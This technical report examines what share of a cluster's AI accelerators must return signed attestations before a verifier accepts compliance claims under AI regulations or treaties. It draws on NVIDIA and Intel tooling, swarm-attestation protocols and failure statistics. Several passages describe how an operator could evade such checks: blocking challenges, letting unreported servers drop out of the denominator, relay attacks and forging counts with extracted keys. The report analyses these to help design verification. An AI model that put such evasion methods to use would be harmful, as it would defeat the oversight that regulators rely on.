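# Quorum thresholds for cluster attestation: how many accelerators may fail to report

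## What an attestation quorum is and why one is needed

An attestation quorum is the minimum share of a computing cluster's AI chips that must report to an outside party before that party accepts a statement about the whole cluster. Quorums are needed in proposals for checking compliance with AI rules set by a national regulator or by a treaty between states. The operator runs the cluster, and the verifier, which could be a regulator, a treaty body or a chip maker, does the checking. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes an operator that aims to prove to the verifier that no undeclared workloads (computing jobs, such as training a model) ran on the cluster.

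*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats this as one part of a larger task, which also includes checking that declared workloads follow the rules and that nobody has hidden whole data centres. A quorum mostly concerns the data centres that the verifier knows about. Every chip that fails to report there is computing power the verifier can't account for. Some chips in a large cluster are always broken, so somebody has to decide how many may fail to report before the cluster's attestation is no longer valid.

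### Clusters and signed reports

A GPU (graphics processing unit) is the kind of chip that does most of the arithmetic in large AI models. The term "accelerator" also covers other chips built for the same work. Operators mount GPUs in servers called nodes, commonly eight to a node. The nodes sit in racks, and a fast network joins the racks so that thousands of GPUs can work on a single training run. A cluster of 1,024 GPUs, small by current standards, fills 128 such nodes. The node matters for counting because technicians usually take out the whole server to replace one broken GPU, which also stops the seven working ones from reporting.

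An attestation is a report, signed with a key held in the hardware, that identifies the device and states what firmware or configuration it runs. Firmware is the low-level software that starts and controls a chip. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of NVIDIA's GPUs, describes how one of them produces such a report. When the GPU starts up, it combines a secret fused into its circuitry with measurements of its firmware to derive a pair of keys. The GPU signs its reports with the private key. The public key is in a certificate signed with the chip's identity key, and further certificates link that one to NVIDIA's root certificate. A verifier follows this chain of certificates, checks the report's signature, and then compares the measurements in the report with those of approved firmware.

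None of this shows when the chip made the report. An operator could record a good report, change the firmware and then replay the recording. To prevent this, the verifier usually sends a fresh random number that the chip must incorporate into its answer. *Remote Attestation* (Banks, Kisiel and Korsholm, 2020) describes this as a challenge and a response. After sending the number, the verifier waits for a set time, called the reporting window. A chip can answer within that window only if it has power, is working and can be reached over the network.

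Each report covers one device, whereas the rules under discussion mostly concern clusters. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes how an operator could prove that it has trained no model above some limit on total computation. The operator would document everything its data centres did, show that none of it contributed to a forbidden training run, and show that the documented work adds up to the data centres' total capacity. If some chips don't report, the total falls short, even if every report received is flawless.

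No single component can supply the total, either. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) points out that a server's main processor can see its own local connections but may know nothing of the cluster's overall layout, and that a network switch has information only about the devices plugged into it. So someone has to collect the separate reports and combine them into a collective attestation, one result that covers many devices. (A combined result can also protect the operator's secrets. Petrie and colleagues want the devices to condense detailed records into a single claim, so that the verifier learns no more than it needs to.)

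The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, has published a template for this as an informational document, not a standard. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes a "composite device", such as a large network router made of separate modules. Each module produces its own signed evidence, and a main module gathers the evidence and passes it to the verifier. Whether the router is trustworthy depends on an appraisal of all the modules. Requiring all the modules is reasonable for a router with a dozen of them, but requiring all the GPUs in a cluster of many thousands would mean that the collective attestation is hardly ever valid.

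### Counting the missing

The declared inventory is the list of accelerators that should report. An accelerator on that list counts as a missing chip if it gives no valid report within the reporting window. The quorum is the share of the declared inventory that must report for the collective attestation to be valid. The allowance is the number or share of chips that may be missing. With N chips on the inventory and a quorum of q, the allowance in whole chips is (1 − q) × N, rounded down.

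If 10 GPUs are missing from an inventory of 1,024, the verifier has 1,014 valid reports, or 99.02%. A 99% quorum allows 10.24 missing GPUs, which rounds down to 10, so the cluster passes. One more failure before the window closes would make it fail. A 99.1% quorum allows only nine missing GPUs, so the same cluster would fail.

That calculation takes the 1,024 for granted, and it shouldn't. Suppose the ten missing GPUs are one dead node of eight plus two single GPUs that have failed in two other nodes. Suppose also that the operator bought 1,064 GPUs and keeps the extra 40 in a storeroom, without power, as spares. The scheduler (the software that assigns machines to jobs) avoids any node with a fault in it, so the current training run has the 125 fully working nodes, which is 1,000 GPUs. A verifier could use any of these totals as its denominator:

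| Declared inventory | Chips listed | Valid reports | Share reporting | Result at a 99% quorum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips owned | 1,064 | 1,014 | 95.3% | Fails |
| Chips installed | 1,024 | 1,014 | 99.0% | Passes, none to spare |
| Chips assigned to the job | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100% | Passes |

It is the same hardware in the same state each time. A quorum quoted without its denominator therefore means very little.

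Counting only the chips assigned to a job makes sense when the verifier wants to know how a particular model was produced. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes that hardware-based checks on a workload typically rely on knowing which chips take part in it, and lists verifying which chips belong to the same cluster as an unsolved problem. But a job list is nearly useless for detecting hidden computing, because the operator writes the list and puts working machines on it, so the share reporting stays near 100% whatever happens on other chips. In the example, 24 installed GPUs are outside the job, and 14 of them are in working order.

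Counting all the chips an operator owns addresses the worry about diversion much better. Petrie and colleagues give the case of an operator who wants to show that all the devices it bought for a data centre are networked together there, and that none have gone to other facilities. Spare chips in storage complicate this count. If they count as missing, an honest operator needs an allowance of 50 chips instead of 10, and a dishonest one gets the same allowance. If the verifier counts only installed chips, spares no longer require a larger allowance, but an operator can reduce the number of chips it must account for by declaring that a GPU has gone into storage.

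The best arrangement is probably to start from the chips owned and subtract only those the verifier can confirm are idle. This may be fairly easy for chips that really are in storage. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) observes that AI chips need racks, cooling and network equipment to run, so an operator can show they are not operating by, for example, stacking them on a table. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) sketches treaty terms that would support this arrangement. States would report the unique identifiers and locations of their advanced AI chips, and would keep the data-centre-quality ones in production sites, data centres, storage or disposal facilities, or in time-limited transit between them.

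Whatever threshold the verifier sets, a quorum can't reveal a chip that was never on the list. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) expects that a census of existing chips would draw on chip makers' records and any government registries, and that some computing power would still be unaccounted for.

### No report and a bad report

A chip can also answer the challenge and fail the check. Its signature is genuine and its random number is fresh, but the firmware it reports is not on the approved list. Here the verifier knows a good deal: which device it is, that the device is switched on, and what is wrong with it. Often the cause is dull. Google Cloud's *Remote attestation of disaggregated machines* (2024) puts most attestation failures in its own data centres down to bugs in software rollouts. A missing chip leaves the verifier with none of that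 knowledge. (A message with an invalid signature belongs with the missing chips, since anyone could have sent it.)

Missing reports and failing reports need separate treatment. If failing chips counted against the allowance, an operator could openly run ten GPUs on forbidden firmware in the example cluster and still pass. But strictness about failing reports gives an operator with a misconfigured chip a reason to unplug its network cable rather than let it report. The allowance limits how many chips an operator can hide this way.

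Ambrosin, Conti and colleagues (2018) argue in *PADS* that it is wrong in principle to conclude that a silent device is compromised. An honest device may be busy, asleep or out of range, while a compromised one may refuse to answer so that it evades detection. Their protocol, designed for large groups of small mobile devices, therefore gives each device one of three results: healthy, compromised or unknown. Other designers do treat silent devices as compromised, and Ahmadi, Le-Papin and colleagues (2024), in *On the Design and Security of Collective Remote Attestation Protocols*, found both rules among the 40 protocols they reviewed.

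An accelerator in a data centre can fail to report for many innocent reasons. The GPU may have died, or its node may be off because another part of the server has failed. The GPU may be on its way back to the manufacturer. A network link may be down, or a technician may have cut the power to a rack to work on the cooling. The chip may have been restarting after a firmware update when the challenge arrived, or it may be fine but the program that collects the reports has crashed.

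There are fewer dishonest reasons for a chip not to report, but they are more serious. The operator may have sold the chip or moved it to another site. The chip may be in its usual rack, running an undeclared job, while the operator blocks the verifier's challenge. It may be running altered firmware that a signed report would expose. Somebody may also have broken into the hardware. In the design that Petrie and colleagues propose, tampering with the chip's enclosure triggers a mechanism that wipes the signing key, so the chip can no longer produce a valid report.

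All of these look the same to the verifier, because in each case the window closes without an answer. The operator can also cause this whenever it likes. Petrie and colleagues similarly note that an owner could defeat a remote off-switch by blocking the "stop" signal, because the owner controls what information reaches the device. A challenge from the verifier could be blocked in the same way.

### Why two-thirds is the wrong number

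The quorum of about two-thirds used in distributed computing does not carry over to attestation. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) shows how a service copied across n machines can keep giving correct answers while up to f of them misbehave arbitrarily. The service must be able to proceed on n − f replies, because f machines may never answer. But the silent machines may be honest and slow, in which case f of the replies received come from faulty machines. Honest replies must outnumber those, so n − 2f must be larger than f, which means n must be at least 3f + 1. With 1,024 machines, f is 341 and 683 replies are enough. Once enough machines agree on a result, the other 341 can't change it. A verifier, however, needs to know what the absent machines are doing, and it can't tell from 683 perfect reports whether the remaining third of the cluster is broken or training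 a secret model. Castro and Liskov also assume that failures are independent and suggest a different administrator for each machine, whereas a single operator controls every GPU in the cluster. The earlier *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease) also aims for agreement among loyal members, so a lieutenant who receives no order can follow a default one, "retreat", but a verifier has no default it can substitute for the whereabouts of a missing GPU.

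### Two errors

The threshold has to be based instead on the two mistakes a verifier can make. In the earlier example of 1,024 installed GPUs and a 99% quorum, an honest operator might have two whole nodes in repair. Sixteen GPUs would then be missing, and the cluster would fail. This false alarm may have consequences for the operator beyond paperwork. Baker and colleagues note that a verifier could presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, and a dead GPU is hard to tell from one whose owner is refusing to cooperate.

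A dishonest operator might have two broken GPUs and be using eight more in another building. The cluster would still pass with ten chips missing, the same number as in the honest cluster in the first example. A stricter quorum would catch this operator but would also produce more false alarms.

How much the eight hidden chips matter depends on what the verifier needs to detect. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* states the aim as verifying that there are "not many" advanced chips in use at undeclared locations. The goal quantity replaces "not many" with a specific number of hidden chips that the verifier has decided it must be able to detect. The detection probability is the chance that the verifier notices a violation of at least that size. If the goal quantity is 100 chips, an operator who hides 100 of the 1,024 exceeds the allowance of ten by at least 90 and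 fails. An allowance of ten is too large if the goal quantity is eight.

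## How existing systems and proposals treat devices that do not report

Nobody appears to have published an allowance for missing chips in an AI cluster. Available attestation software checks one server at a time, and its makers say little about missing chips. Research on large groups of small devices has examined absence more closely, but the resulting protocols, like NVIDIA's fleet monitoring service, only provide a count or a list, and the verifier still has to pick the threshold.

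### One result for a whole server

NVIDIA offers a verification tool for servers with eight of its H100 GPUs. The tool checks the GPUs and the NVSwitches, the chips through which the GPUs exchange data. It is designed for confidential computing, which protects a customer's data from whoever runs the machine. A strict rule makes sense for that purpose because a single compromised GPU or switch could leak the data.

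NVIDIA's *Architecture* sets out the procedure in 16 steps. The tool first counts the GPUs and switches in the server and checks that each one has the right settings for confidential computing. It then collects a signed report from each GPU and verifies the reports, either on the server or through NVIDIA's remote service. If the GPUs pass, the tool does the same for the switches. If the switches pass, it checks the topology, meaning whether the devices have secure connections to each other in the expected arrangement. Finally, it determines the overall result, sets the GPUs' "ready" state (which allows them to accept work) and shows the user the status of every check and every device.

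A GPU that reports but fails its check therefore stops the procedure before the tool checks the switches or the topology. It is less clear how the tool handles a missing GPU. The tool counts the devices it finds, but none of the 16 steps explicitly compares that count with the number of GPUs the server should have. If one of the eight GPUs has stopped working and no longer shows up, the tool may count seven and continue. The topology check might catch the gap, since seven GPUs are presumably not the expected arrangement, but NVIDIA doesn't say so. NVIDIA also doesn't say whether the tool still sets the ready state after a failed check.

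NVIDIA's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example* shows a successful run on a server with eight GPUs and four switches. The tool prints one result, "True", for all eight GPUs together, and another for the four switches. It checks them against built-in policy files that the user can't change, so a verifier can't configure it to accept seven GPUs out of eight.

Intel's attestation service, Trust Authority, can forward GPU reports to NVIDIA for checking, and it leaves more of the decision to the verifier. Intel (2026) describes a request that covers up to eight GPUs and returns a single true-or-false value, plus detailed results for each GPU. The single value is the main one to use for a pass-or-fail decision, but a verifier can also write a policy on the individual results. Such a policy could presumably accept a server in which seven GPUs pass and one fails.

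The true-or-false value covers only the GPUs in the request. Intel's software gathers reports from all the supported GPUs it finds on the server, and a request may contain as few as one report. A server with eight GPUs, one of them dead, could perhaps send seven reports and still get "true" back, and a verifier without its own list of the server's GPUs could not detect that one was missing. A working GPU of an unsupported model may cause more trouble than a dead one, because a single unsupported GPU produces an error in the C version of Intel's software.

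Intel also warns about failures on the verifier's side. If NVIDIA's remote service is down or too slow, Trust Authority returns an error and issues no result, and the random number that proves the reports are fresh can expire during a long delay. Healthy GPUs then have no result, through no fault of the operator. Allowing a few GPUs to be missing is a poor remedy, since an outage at NVIDIA could affect every server in the cluster at once. Automatic retries, which Intel recommends, are better. Intel also offers a local checker, which still gets its reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA but depends less on the remote service at the moment of the check.

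At eight GPUs per request, a cluster of 1,024 GPUs needs 128 requests and one of 100,000 needs 12,500. Someone then has to combine the results, and the rule for combining them can matter as much as the quorum. The earlier cluster of 1,024 GPUs had one dead node and one dead GPU in each of two other nodes. It just passes a 99% quorum if the verifier counts individual GPUs. If the verifier counts a node only when all eight of its GPUs pass, the cluster loses three nodes, or 24 GPUs, and fails at 97.7%.

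Larger units make this worse. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 puts 72 GPUs in one rack. A conference abstract by two NVIDIA engineers (Nertney and Gilson, 2026) describes the challenge of attesting dozens of GPUs, CPUs and switches "as a unified trusted system", but gives no rule for a rack with only 71 working GPUs. If one dead GPU invalidated its whole rack, 14 dead GPUs in 14 different racks would remove 1,008 GPUs from the count, enough to break a 99% quorum in a cluster of 100,000.

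Nertney and Gilson list two open problems that are relevant to quorums. The first is that standards for attestation policy have gaps, and a rule about absent devices would probably belong in such a policy. The second is the relay attack, in which a device forwards a challenge to another device elsewhere and passes back the answer. If the attack succeeds, a chip in another building can count as present, and the share of devices reporting will be overstated.

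### Counting devices in a swarm

Security researchers have also faced the problem of handling many reports from sensors, factory controllers and other small networked devices. They call a large group of these devices a swarm. *SEDA* (Asokan, Brasser and colleagues, 2015) describes an early protocol for swarms. The verifier sends its challenge to one device, which passes it to its neighbours, which pass it on to theirs, so that the devices form a tree. Each device checks the software of the devices directly below it and adds its findings to the totals from further down. The first device signs the final totals and returns them to the verifier.

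The verifier learns how many devices passed without reading a separate report from each. It can conclude that the whole swarm is healthy only if that number equals the number of devices known to be in the swarm. If 1,014 out of 1,024 pass, the verifier has to decide how to treat the other ten, but the count doesn't show which of them have altered software and which never answered.

SEDA also assumes an attacker who can alter software but not hardware. This is reasonable for some swarms, but not for a data centre whose operator owns every machine and may be the one cheating. An operator who had extracted the keys from a device high in the tree could make it pass up a false count, and the verifier would then see a full quorum when there was none.

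How much the verifier should learn is a question that Carpent, ElDefrawy and colleagues (2017) took up in *Lightweight Swarm Attestation*, the paper that introduced the LISA protocols. They proposed a measure called "quality of swarm attestation", which grades a protocol by how much information its result contains. For the cluster of 1,024 GPUs with ten missing, the grades would work out like this:

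| Grade | What the verifier receives | Result for the example cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | One pass or fail for the whole group | Fail |
| Intermediate | Something in between, such as a count | 1,014 passed |
| List | The identity of each device that passed | 1,014 serial numbers |
| Full | The list, plus how the devices are connected | 1,014 serial numbers and a map of the network |

To apply a quorum, a verifier needs at least a count of the devices that reported. A pass/fail result isn't enough, because someone has already applied a threshold (usually 100%). A list of the devices that reported is considerably better than a count, because the verifier can compare it with the declared inventory to identify the missing chips, and with last month's list to see whether the same chips were missing then. Collecting this detail requires more messages and reveals more about an AI company's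 network, and a map of that network could show rivals how the company builds its clusters.

None of these grades, even the highest, requires a protocol to specify how many absences the verifier should accept.

The *DARPA* protocol (Ibrahim, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2016) comes closer to a rule, but it limits how long a device may go without reporting rather than how many devices may fail to report. The name stands for Device Attestation Resilient to Physical Attacks and is unrelated to the American research agency. The protocol assumes that an attacker must take a device offline for some minimum time to tamper with its hardware. Every device therefore sends a regular signal, called a heartbeat, which the other devices record. If tampering takes at least an hour and heartbeats come more often than that, a captured device will miss at least one. The verifier collects the records and treats any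 device with a missing heartbeat as possibly captured.

The verifier still has to estimate how long an attack would take, and if the estimate is too long, a fast attacker can escape detection. Without changes, the rule also suits data centres poorly, because a node removed for repair may be off for days, far longer than any plausible limit, and would be counted as captured. The rule would also generate too many records at this scale. If each of 100,000 GPUs had to record a heartbeat from all the others, one round would produce about ten billion entries. A data centre could avoid this by sending all the heartbeats to one collector.

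Even so, the idea of timing absences seems worth keeping. Two clusters may each have ten chips missing today, but in one the ten change from week to week as technicians fix them, while in the other the same ten have been gone for six months. The daily counts are identical, but a heartbeat record would show the difference. The assumption behind DARPA also suggests checking a chip more closely when it returns from a long absence, since a valid signature is weaker evidence once somebody has had days alone with the hardware.

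### Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA already collects heartbeats from data centres through Fleet Intelligence, its monitoring service for GPUs. The operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each server to send information about the server's condition to NVIDIA's cloud. NVIDIA first presented the service as optional. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a Bloomberg report that computing providers in the region now had to enrol to become official NVIDIA partners. On 30 November, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia adds AI chip tracking, security chiefs ahead of Huang's hearings*, NVIDIA said that AI cloud providers outside the United States that rent out its chips must use the service, so that export officials can audit where the chips are and whether they are genuine.

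NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence is probably the closest thing in commercial use to the reporting that a quorum would need. NVIDIA says it covers more than 100,000 GPUs. That is about as many as the largest cluster in this subject's usual examples, but they are spread over many customers, and the figure doesn't show what share of their chips those customers have enrolled. The service supports attestation only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs. It can monitor the older Hopper GPUs but not attest them, so the number of GPUs that give a signed report may be well below 100,000.

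NVIDIA's *Get nodes overview and states* lists each server's agent as online, offline or unknown. A separate field gives the result of the integrity check, which can be verified, unverified, degraded, pending, unsupported or unknown. A server full of Hopper GPUs could be online all year without producing one valid attestation. Only the integrity check should count toward a quorum, because the GPU signs the evidence for it, whereas the heartbeat comes from the agent, a program on a server that the operator controls.

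NVIDIA said when it released the service that the integrity check runs daily or on demand. With daily checks, a GPU that passes in the morning and is removed from the building at noon may still have a passing result on file that evening. The records include the time of the last check, so a verifier could refuse results older than, for example, an hour. It would then have to request a fresh check of the whole fleet, and any server that was restarting at the time would be missing from the results.

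NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes for versions 1.1 to 1.9 show how the service has handled absent machines. Version 1.8 added a chart of the percentage of machines online over the previous ten days. This resembles a quorum figure, except that it counts machines instead of GPUs and the notes mention no threshold that triggers an action. Version 1.4 fixed a fault in which one invisible GPU stopped the agent from sending initial information about the entire server. The agent now reports on the GPUs it can see. In effect, NVIDIA treated all-or-nothing reporting as a bug, which is understandable in a tool meant to help operators find broken hardware.

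Other fixes in the same notes show that the count itself can be wrong. In version 1.1, NVIDIA fixed a fault that left some GPUs marked as "up" despite certain errors. In version 1.3, it fixed duplicate serial numbers for its GB200 GPUs. A verifier counting distinct serial numbers would have found too few chips even if the operator had hidden none.

A larger problem is that the operator decides which servers are in the denominator. NVIDIA's *Inventory* guide describes the operator adding each server by installing the agent and enrolling it with a token. Suppose an operator has bought 1,024 GPUs in 128 servers, but one server was never enrolled and another is enrolled but offline. Then 126 of the 127 enrolled servers are online (99.2%), compared with 126 of the 128 purchased servers (98.4%). The cluster would meet a 99% quorum if only enrolled servers counted, but not if all purchased servers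 did.

Since version 1.7, an operator has also been able to have the service automatically remove servers from the list after they have been offline for a chosen period. This keeps scrapped servers off the dashboard, but in a compliance check it would let the denominator shrink until the share reporting looked healthy. Removed machines stay in the inventory reports, and NVIDIA's *List node removal history* describes a log that records whether the system or a person removed each one. The log's filter shows only automatic removals by default, so an auditor would have to change it to see a machine that somebody deleted by hand the day before an audit.

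The service can also produce a signed inventory. NVIDIA's *Get inventory report* describes a file, signed with NVIDIA's key, that gives each server's serial numbers, integrity status, last check and, where relevant, removal time. The file resembles a collective attestation because one signature covers many devices, but it has no field for whether the fleet as a whole passes or for a required share. The request accepts filters by location, group, tag and period, so an auditor would want to make the request directly, or at least know which filters the operator used.

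With these pieces, an auditor could work out a quorum by counting the serial numbers in an unfiltered signed report whose GPUs passed a recent check, then dividing by the declared inventory from NVIDIA's sales records instead of the enrolment list. The auditor would have no official number to compare the result with, because NVIDIA seems to have published no minimum share of chips that a cloud provider must keep reporting, either in its documentation or in the November announcement as the press described it. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that the company also gave no timetable and no details of how the location checks would work in an audit. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* adds that NVIDIA disclosed no enforcement procedures or penalties.

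Defending his dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer under investigation for suspected chip diversion, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that NVIDIA had "counted every one" of its GPUs there, Tom's Hardware reported. (Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.) A count can reach 100% even if some GPUs couldn't answer a challenge that day, because an inspector can still count a dead GPU. NVIDIA plans to continue physical inspections after delivery, which suggests that it doesn't expect the software alone to settle every case.

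### What proposals for AI agreements say

The main proposals for verifying agreements about AI don't seem to specify how many chips may be missing from a declared data centre. These include Baker and colleagues' study of verification, Petrie and colleagues' design for guarantees built into hardware, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) gives a formula for how many chips an inspector should sample, which is a different quantity.

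Some of these proposals nearly imply that no accelerator may fail to report. Petrie and colleagues propose that an operator's documented work should add up to its total capacity. Under that rule, ten dead GPUs out of 1,024 would leave almost 1% of the capacity unexplained. The verifier can subtract those ten from the total, but only if it already accepts that they are dead. The method therefore needs a rule for missing chips before the verifier can compare work with capacity.

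Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier could presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate. This runs into a similar difficulty, because the verifier has to decide what counts as a refusal. It should count 5,000 GPUs failing to answer for a month, but not one GPU failing to answer for an hour, so it needs a threshold for the number of GPUs, the length of time, or both.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* uses the phrase "not many" for advanced chips in use at undeclared locations, which allows some tolerance. It would be a mistake to apply the same tolerance to silent chips in declared data centres, because "not many" limits only chips that somebody has hidden, and an allowance for silent chips must also cover broken ones.

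It isn't very surprising that the number is missing, because much of this work is still about whether the hardware can produce reports that a rival state would trust. But before the first check under any such agreement, an operator would have to know whether ten dead GPUs put it in breach.

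## How many accelerators are out of service at any moment

Ten dead GPUs out of 1,024 may be normal or alarming, depending on the cluster's outage fraction, the share of its chips that are out of service for honest reasons at a given moment. Operators more often publish failure counts, because one failed chip can stop a training job that uses thousands. But a quorum depends on how many chips are out at once, and failure counts are a poor guide to that because they leave out repair time. A cluster with ten failures a day, each fixed within an hour, averages less than half a chip out of service, while a cluster with one failure a day and ten-day repairs averages ten.

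### Turning failures into an outage fraction

The calculation needs three quantities: how often chips fail, how long they take to report again, and how many chips one failure silences.

Outage fraction ≈ failures per chip-hour × hours to repair × chips silenced per failure

This formula is an application of Little's law, a result from queueing theory. The average number of customers in a shop equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the average time they stay, and the same rule applies to chips that are out of service. The formula slightly overestimates their number because a chip that is already out can't fail again, but the error is negligible when only 1% or 2% are out.

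The usual baseline is the training run for Llama 3, a language model that Meta released in 2024. Lablup, which makes software for managing GPU clusters, cites Meta's count of 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 H100 GPUs in its operations report *From Detection to Recovery* (2026). That is roughly one interruption per 50,000 GPU-hours. At the same rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have one every half hour. In *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism*, Arfeen, Mudigere and colleagues (2025) use Meta's finding that hardware caused 78% of the interruptions. They assume that failed hardware takes three or five days to replace, but note that this may be too short for parts in such high demand.

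With five-day (120-hour) repairs and one silent GPU per failure, the outage fraction is 0.78 × 120 ÷ 50,000, or about 0.19%. If the failed GPU's eight-GPU node goes dark every time, it is about 1.5%. A cluster of 1,024 GPUs would then have about 2 or 15 GPUs out on average, one of 16,384 would have 31 or 246, and one of 100,000 would have 190 or 1,500. The repair time matters as much as the failure rate:

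| Repair time | Only the failed GPU is silent | Its eight-GPU node is silent |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 0.02% | 0.15% |
| 3 days | 0.11% | 0.90% |
| 5 days | 0.19% | 1.5% |
| 14 days | 0.52% | 4.2% |

Meta reported the failure count for its own cluster. The repair times are assumptions.

Arfeen and colleagues fed the same inputs into a simulation of a cluster of about 32,000 GPUs, adding a three-hour recovery for software failures. For 81% of the 15 simulated days, more than 0.1% of the GPUs were down. This is a useful check on the arithmetic, but it isn't independent evidence, because the simulation uses Meta's failure rate. The other 19% may mostly reflect how the simulation started. At Meta's rate, the cluster has about 12 hardware failures a day, so if every GPU was working at the start, it would have taken 2.7 days, or 18% of the 15, to accumulate the 32 failures that make up 0.1%.

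### Silent chips and silent nodes

The verifier needs to know how the operator carries out repairs, because eight times as many GPUs stop reporting if a failure takes out a whole eight-GPU node instead of a single GPU. *AIReSim* (2026), which presents a cluster reliability simulator, describes taking failed servers offline for testing and possible repair as the common way to handle recurring faults. *Guard* (2026) sets out a procedure for a cluster with thousands of GPUs in eight-GPU nodes. A node with GPU or network errors goes through increasingly drastic recovery steps, then either returns for further checks or leaves the cluster and is replaced.

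A node can be out of service and still be able to report. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) describes a case on Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, in which an error in one GPU's control processor kept a node out of service for 23 hours. The node was first drained, meaning that running jobs could finish but it got no new ones, and then rebooted. It had power while draining, so its healthy GPUs could presumably have signed reports, as could those in a repaired node undergoing tests. An eight-GPU node that sends no reports for five days is therefore probably near the upper end for an ordinary repair.

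Counting the GPU-hours of silence that each failure causes is more accurate. Suppose technicians shut down an eight-GPU node for 12 hours to remove a faulty GPU, then send that GPU to the manufacturer for 14 days. Seven GPUs are silent for 12 hours and the faulty one for 336, for a total of 420 GPU-hours. At Meta's failure rate, about 0.66% of GPUs would then be out of service at any moment, or 7 out of 1,024. If the whole node were silent for five days instead, each failure would cause 960 GPU-hours of silence.

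Putting a spare GPU in the empty slot gets the node working again but doesn't account for the old GPU. If the declared inventory lists chips by serial number, the old one counts as missing until it comes back or the operator removes it from the list.

### Interruptions that leave the chip working

An interruption stops a job but often leaves the chip intact. *Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo* (2026) gives an extreme example from a cluster of 918 GPUs that served AI models, where the serving software restarted 5,762 times in 18 weeks. Most of the failures left the GPU intact, and the median recovery took 3.5 minutes. If we assumed that each restart meant a dead eight-GPU node and a five-day repair, we would estimate that about 1,830 GPUs were out at once, twice as many as the cluster had.

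Even a hardware error may not require a repair. NVIDIA's driver gives each kind of fault a numeric code, and Lablup lists the remedy for each code it saw. Some faults require only restarting the program, while others require resetting the GPU or rebooting the node. A GPU that works again after a reboot would typically stop reporting for minutes, and a verifier with a longer reporting window might not detect the gap.

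Lablup also reproduces a breakdown of faults in ByteDance clusters with more than 10,000 GPUs. Only two categories clearly stop a GPU from reporting immediately, which are GPUs detached from their server (2.0%) and machines unreachable over the network (6.0%). Software faults account for 28.0%. Memory errors are the largest category at 38.9%, and a GPU with a memory error may well be able to sign a report until somebody shuts it down. For many faults, the GPU therefore probably stops reporting only when it is taken out of service for repair.

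Network links also fail without harming the chips behind them, though it is unclear how often. *MCCL* (Ferrero, Castellano and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that if each link between a server and its switch lasted five years on average, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have its first job failure within half an hour. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (Borrill, 2026) cites a far lower rate from Alibaba, where 0.057% of such links fail each month. With one link per GPU, 100,000 GPUs would have about 57 link failures a month, or one every 13 hours. A GPU whose link has failed is still running, and it can report if the reports travel over another network. The cluster that Lablup studied, for example, keeps management traffic physically separate from training traffic.

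Other faults only make a component slow. Ferrero and colleagues cite measurements in which slowdowns caused by network congestion lasted 72 minutes on average. A slow GPU can badly slow a training job and still answer a challenge on time.

Interruption counts can also miss dead chips. One GPU in the Lablup study developed more and more memory faults, which the hardware corrected without raising an error code. Eventually the server stopped detecting the GPU, and the operators replaced it. A spare GPU that dies while idle wouldn't interrupt a job.

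The number of nodes left out of a job is also a poor count of missing chips. The Lablup cluster had 63 nodes and its main training jobs used 60, so each of those jobs left out three nodes, or 4.8% of the cluster. Across 224 training sessions, three nodes accounted for more than half of these exclusions. The operators deliberately kept many of the most-excluded nodes out of the main job because they suspected poor performance, and gave them smaller jobs instead. Those nodes were switched on and could have reported.

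### Measurements from newer clusters

Cui and colleagues come closest to measuring an outage fraction directly. They used Delta's system logs, which covered 1,168 GPUs over 855 days to May 2024, to calculate that a GPU node was available 99.5% of the time, so on average 0.5% of nodes were out. At the same fraction, about 5 GPUs would be out in a cluster of 1,024, 82 in one of 16,384 and 500 in one of 100,000.

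Delta may not be typical of a cluster that trains large models. Its A100 GPUs were busy about 51% of the time and its A40s about 40%, whereas GPU utilisation in the Lablup cluster stayed above 99% during stable training. Delta's H100s were still in early deployment, so most of the evidence concerns the A100s and A40s. Cui and colleagues also used an emulation to estimate that larger systems would need 5–20% more capacity than their work requires, so that the work can continue through failures. This is an estimate of the spare hardware needed, not of the share of chips that are broken.

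Lablup's own data are newer but cover fewer chips. Lablup and four other organisations jointly ran the cluster of 504 B200 GPUs, and Lablup's report covers 55 days in late 2025. The operators recorded 17 failure events, or 21 failures when each affected node is counted separately: 13 in GPU hardware, four slowdowns and four of unknown cause. The 13 hardware failures amount to one per 51,000 GPU-hours, compared with one per 65,000 for Meta's hardware failures. The difference is too small to mean much, because with only 13 events the true figure could be anywhere between about 30,000 and 96,000 GPU-hours, and Meta's count also includes faults outside the GPUs.

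Failures in the Lablup cluster also tended to recur on the same nodes. Of the ten failures traced to a particular node through error codes, three occurred on one node and two on another. The range above assumes that failures are independent, so it is too narrow.

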